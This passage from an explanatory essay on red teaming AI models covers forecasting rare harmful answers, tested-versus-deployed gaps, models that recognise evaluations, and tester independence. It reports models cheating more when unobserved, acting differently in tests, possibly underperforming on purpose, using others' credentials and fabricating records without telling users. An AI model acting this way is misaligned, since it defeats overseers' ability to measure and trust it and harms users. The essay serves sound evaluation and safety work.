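2. Estimate p for each, either by sampling many answers or by reading the model's probability for a particular harmful answer.
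3. Take the ten requests with the highest p and convert each value to a score, −log(−log p).
4. Plot the scores against log n, where one request in n has a score at least that high. Fit a straight line and extend it to larger values of n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If the top 1 in 100 requests have a p of at least 0.1% and the top 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 1%, −log p has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, p is at least 4.6% for the top 1 in 10,000, 13% for the top 1 in 100,000 and 26% for the top 1 in a million. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would very probably miss this risk.

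Tiny risks can add up across different requests, just as they do across repeated tries of the same one, so a harmful answer can become likely even though no single request looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 requests and checked it against 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted p for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

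The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, then the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Because the values of p in this experiment were tiny, these misses amounted to less than two percentage points on average. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted when the worst request would have a p above 50%.

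These results cover deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. That might be enough for the debt-advice company. If it tests 1,000 requests and gets 50 fraud attempts a day, it will take about 55 years to receive a million. A service that gets a billion requests a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, would receive a million harmful requests in ten days. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but they haven't checked.

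A more serious limitation for both is that the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model, and the test and deployment requests came from the same source. If visitors learn from one another which requests work, the real requests will soon be worse than those used in the forecast. The company can reduce this problem by repeating the forecast with recent requests from its logs. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers also monitor the highest p among incoming requests, which could warn them before a harmful answer appears.

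### When the tested system isn't the deployed one

All these calculations apply only to the version the team tested. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer that had relied on the earlier model's red-team results would have missed the drop in jailbreak resistance.

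Adding tools can create new risks even if the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues argue that a safe model can become dangerous once it can run code or make payments, so red teams should test the whole product. They cite surveys of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested models without considering how people would use them. If the debt-advice company lets its assistant send emails for customers, a visitor who could previously get it to write a phishing email might also get it to send one, which the 200 earlier attempts did not test.

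A team may also leave out whole types of harm. The company's fraud tests provide no evidence of how the assistant responds to a customer who mentions suicide. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recommends that reports name the significant risks that testers knowingly left out. Without such a list, a reader can't tell whether a risk is missing because it is small or because nobody looked for it.

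### Models that recognise tests

A model can recognise a test and behave differently in it, which may be the most difficult gap to close. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, notes that the resulting error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Six OpenAI models did worse in a safety test than in similar real situations, according to *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether the models respected warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the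 test. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

A model's guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated genuine warnings as attacks. Hsu and Arnesen then told models only that this was an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Stating the right or the wrong objective, however, moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The test cases and real cases were only roughly comparable, and six models are too few to generalise from.

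Other evidence suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and the paper found no systematic effect of test recognition on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the right answer, but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

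A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line at the start of the prompt telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may still be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

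Developers can't correct for a model recognising tests by counting how often it mentions being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic also looked for recognition in Mythos 5.2's internal signals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored high enough to suggest that recognition had influenced a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the system card gives little indication of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know whether to adjust the results up or down.

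*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Declining seems better than publishing a score nobody can interpret. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also considers that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, but plans to keep parallel lines of argument rather than depend on behavioural tests alone.

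Developers can get more useful evidence by checking whether a model can tell it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and whether they could distinguish evaluation from deployment. A developer can run the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test, and compare the results with similar cases in its logs. For fraud attempts, the debt-advice company could run the version without clues by having testers use the public website and write like real customers. Its membership inference test should be less affected, because the attack measures how well the model predicts a record and doesn't require the model to decide what to do.

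### Access, independence and incentives

Testers' access affects how likely they are to find weaknesses. A tester who can see the detector's scores can quickly learn which changes to a request lower them, while someone limited to the public website has to guess. The company might reasonably test with website access alone if its threat model covers only anonymous visitors. But attackers may have months and testers only a week, and extra access can partly make up for the shorter time.

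Feffer and colleagues found large differences in resources across six red-teaming exercises on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, while two of the exercises with experts ran for six or seven months before release. People with little time kept testing the same kinds of harm because those easily produced harmful answers. A company could discourage this by paying for each new weakness rather than for each successful attempt.

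Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, whereas an external team may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. They suggest combining the two and requiring the developer to disclose what the testers recommended. For the debt-advice company, this could mean hiring outside testers, letting them publish their conclusions and committing in advance to the limit of four successful attempts. The testers' next contract shouldn't depend on the result, because needing to please the company would make them less independent.

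Outside testing has wide support in principle. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of people at leading AI labs in which 98% agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes a public red-teaming programme, reports few attempts at large-scale third-party testing.

### Whether red teaming is security theater

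Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", reassuring people without protecting them. They reviewed 104 research papers as well as the six exercises, and found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, what attackers can do or what developers should report. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and only three had published examples of what the testers found. Reports often left it unclear whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which developers offer assurance simply by saying that they ran a test.

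*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that most AI red teaming looks for technical faults in models, although red teaming began as a broader way to question whether a plan would work. A team taking that broader approach might ask why the debt-advice company needs to train its assistant on customer records, a question it could not answer from any number of failed attacks.

In every exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and the critics don't claim it is useless. Their evidence dates from 2024 or earlier and covers only what companies disclosed. Since then, at least one developer, OpenAI, has acted on bad results by shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

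A developer can answer much of the criticism by making narrower claims and supporting them with more than red teaming. Clymer and colleagues' safety case does this with deliberately cautious assumptions, and differential privacy can add a formal guarantee. Testing after launch can show that an earlier claim is no longer true. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each. Infobae reports that the audits found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task and fabricated records without telling the user.

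This answer is convincing only if the assumptions are cautious and somebody acts on the results. A developer can be cautious about every attack it has considered and still overlook one. A formal guarantee may cover a risk that few people are worried about, and monitoring may detect a failure only after it has harmed someone. But the answer does make the dispute easier to settle, because outsiders can check a narrow claim, such as that testers with an estimated detection power of 80% found no easily exploited weakness in a named version, and that finding one would have stopped the launch. The critics' description does fit a vague announcement such as "experts red-teamed our assistant".

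### Which claims the evidence can support

The debt-advice company could use the following table to decide what to write in its safety case.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack that staff have replayed and checked | This version has this weakness | How many other weaknesses it has |
| No successes in 200 independent attempts | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1.5% of similar attempts succeed | Attackers who choose better methods |
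| No cheap weakness found by a team with 80% detection power | A cheap weakness is less likely than before, for example 17% instead of 50% | Weaknesses harder to find than those used to estimate the power |
| A forecast from elicitation probabilities | A rough estimate of the worst case among up to 1,000 times as many similar requests | Attackers who adapt, and new kinds of request |
| A membership inference attack that finds few members | This attack reveals little about the tested records | Stronger attacks |
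| A privacy audit that doesn't contradict the claimed ε | The audit found no sign of a faulty guarantee | Faults that a stronger audit would reveal |
| A differential privacy proof, with correctly written training code | No attack on the trained model can exceed the stated limits for one record | Customers with several records, and leaks from other systems |
| A robustness certificate | The answer stays the same under every change up to the stated size | Whether the answer is right, and larger changes |
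| Good behaviour in simulated scenarios | The model behaves well in situations that look like these tests | Real situations that the model treats differently |
| Monitoring after launch | The failures that staff detected occurred at this rate | Failures that nobody noticed, and future attacks |
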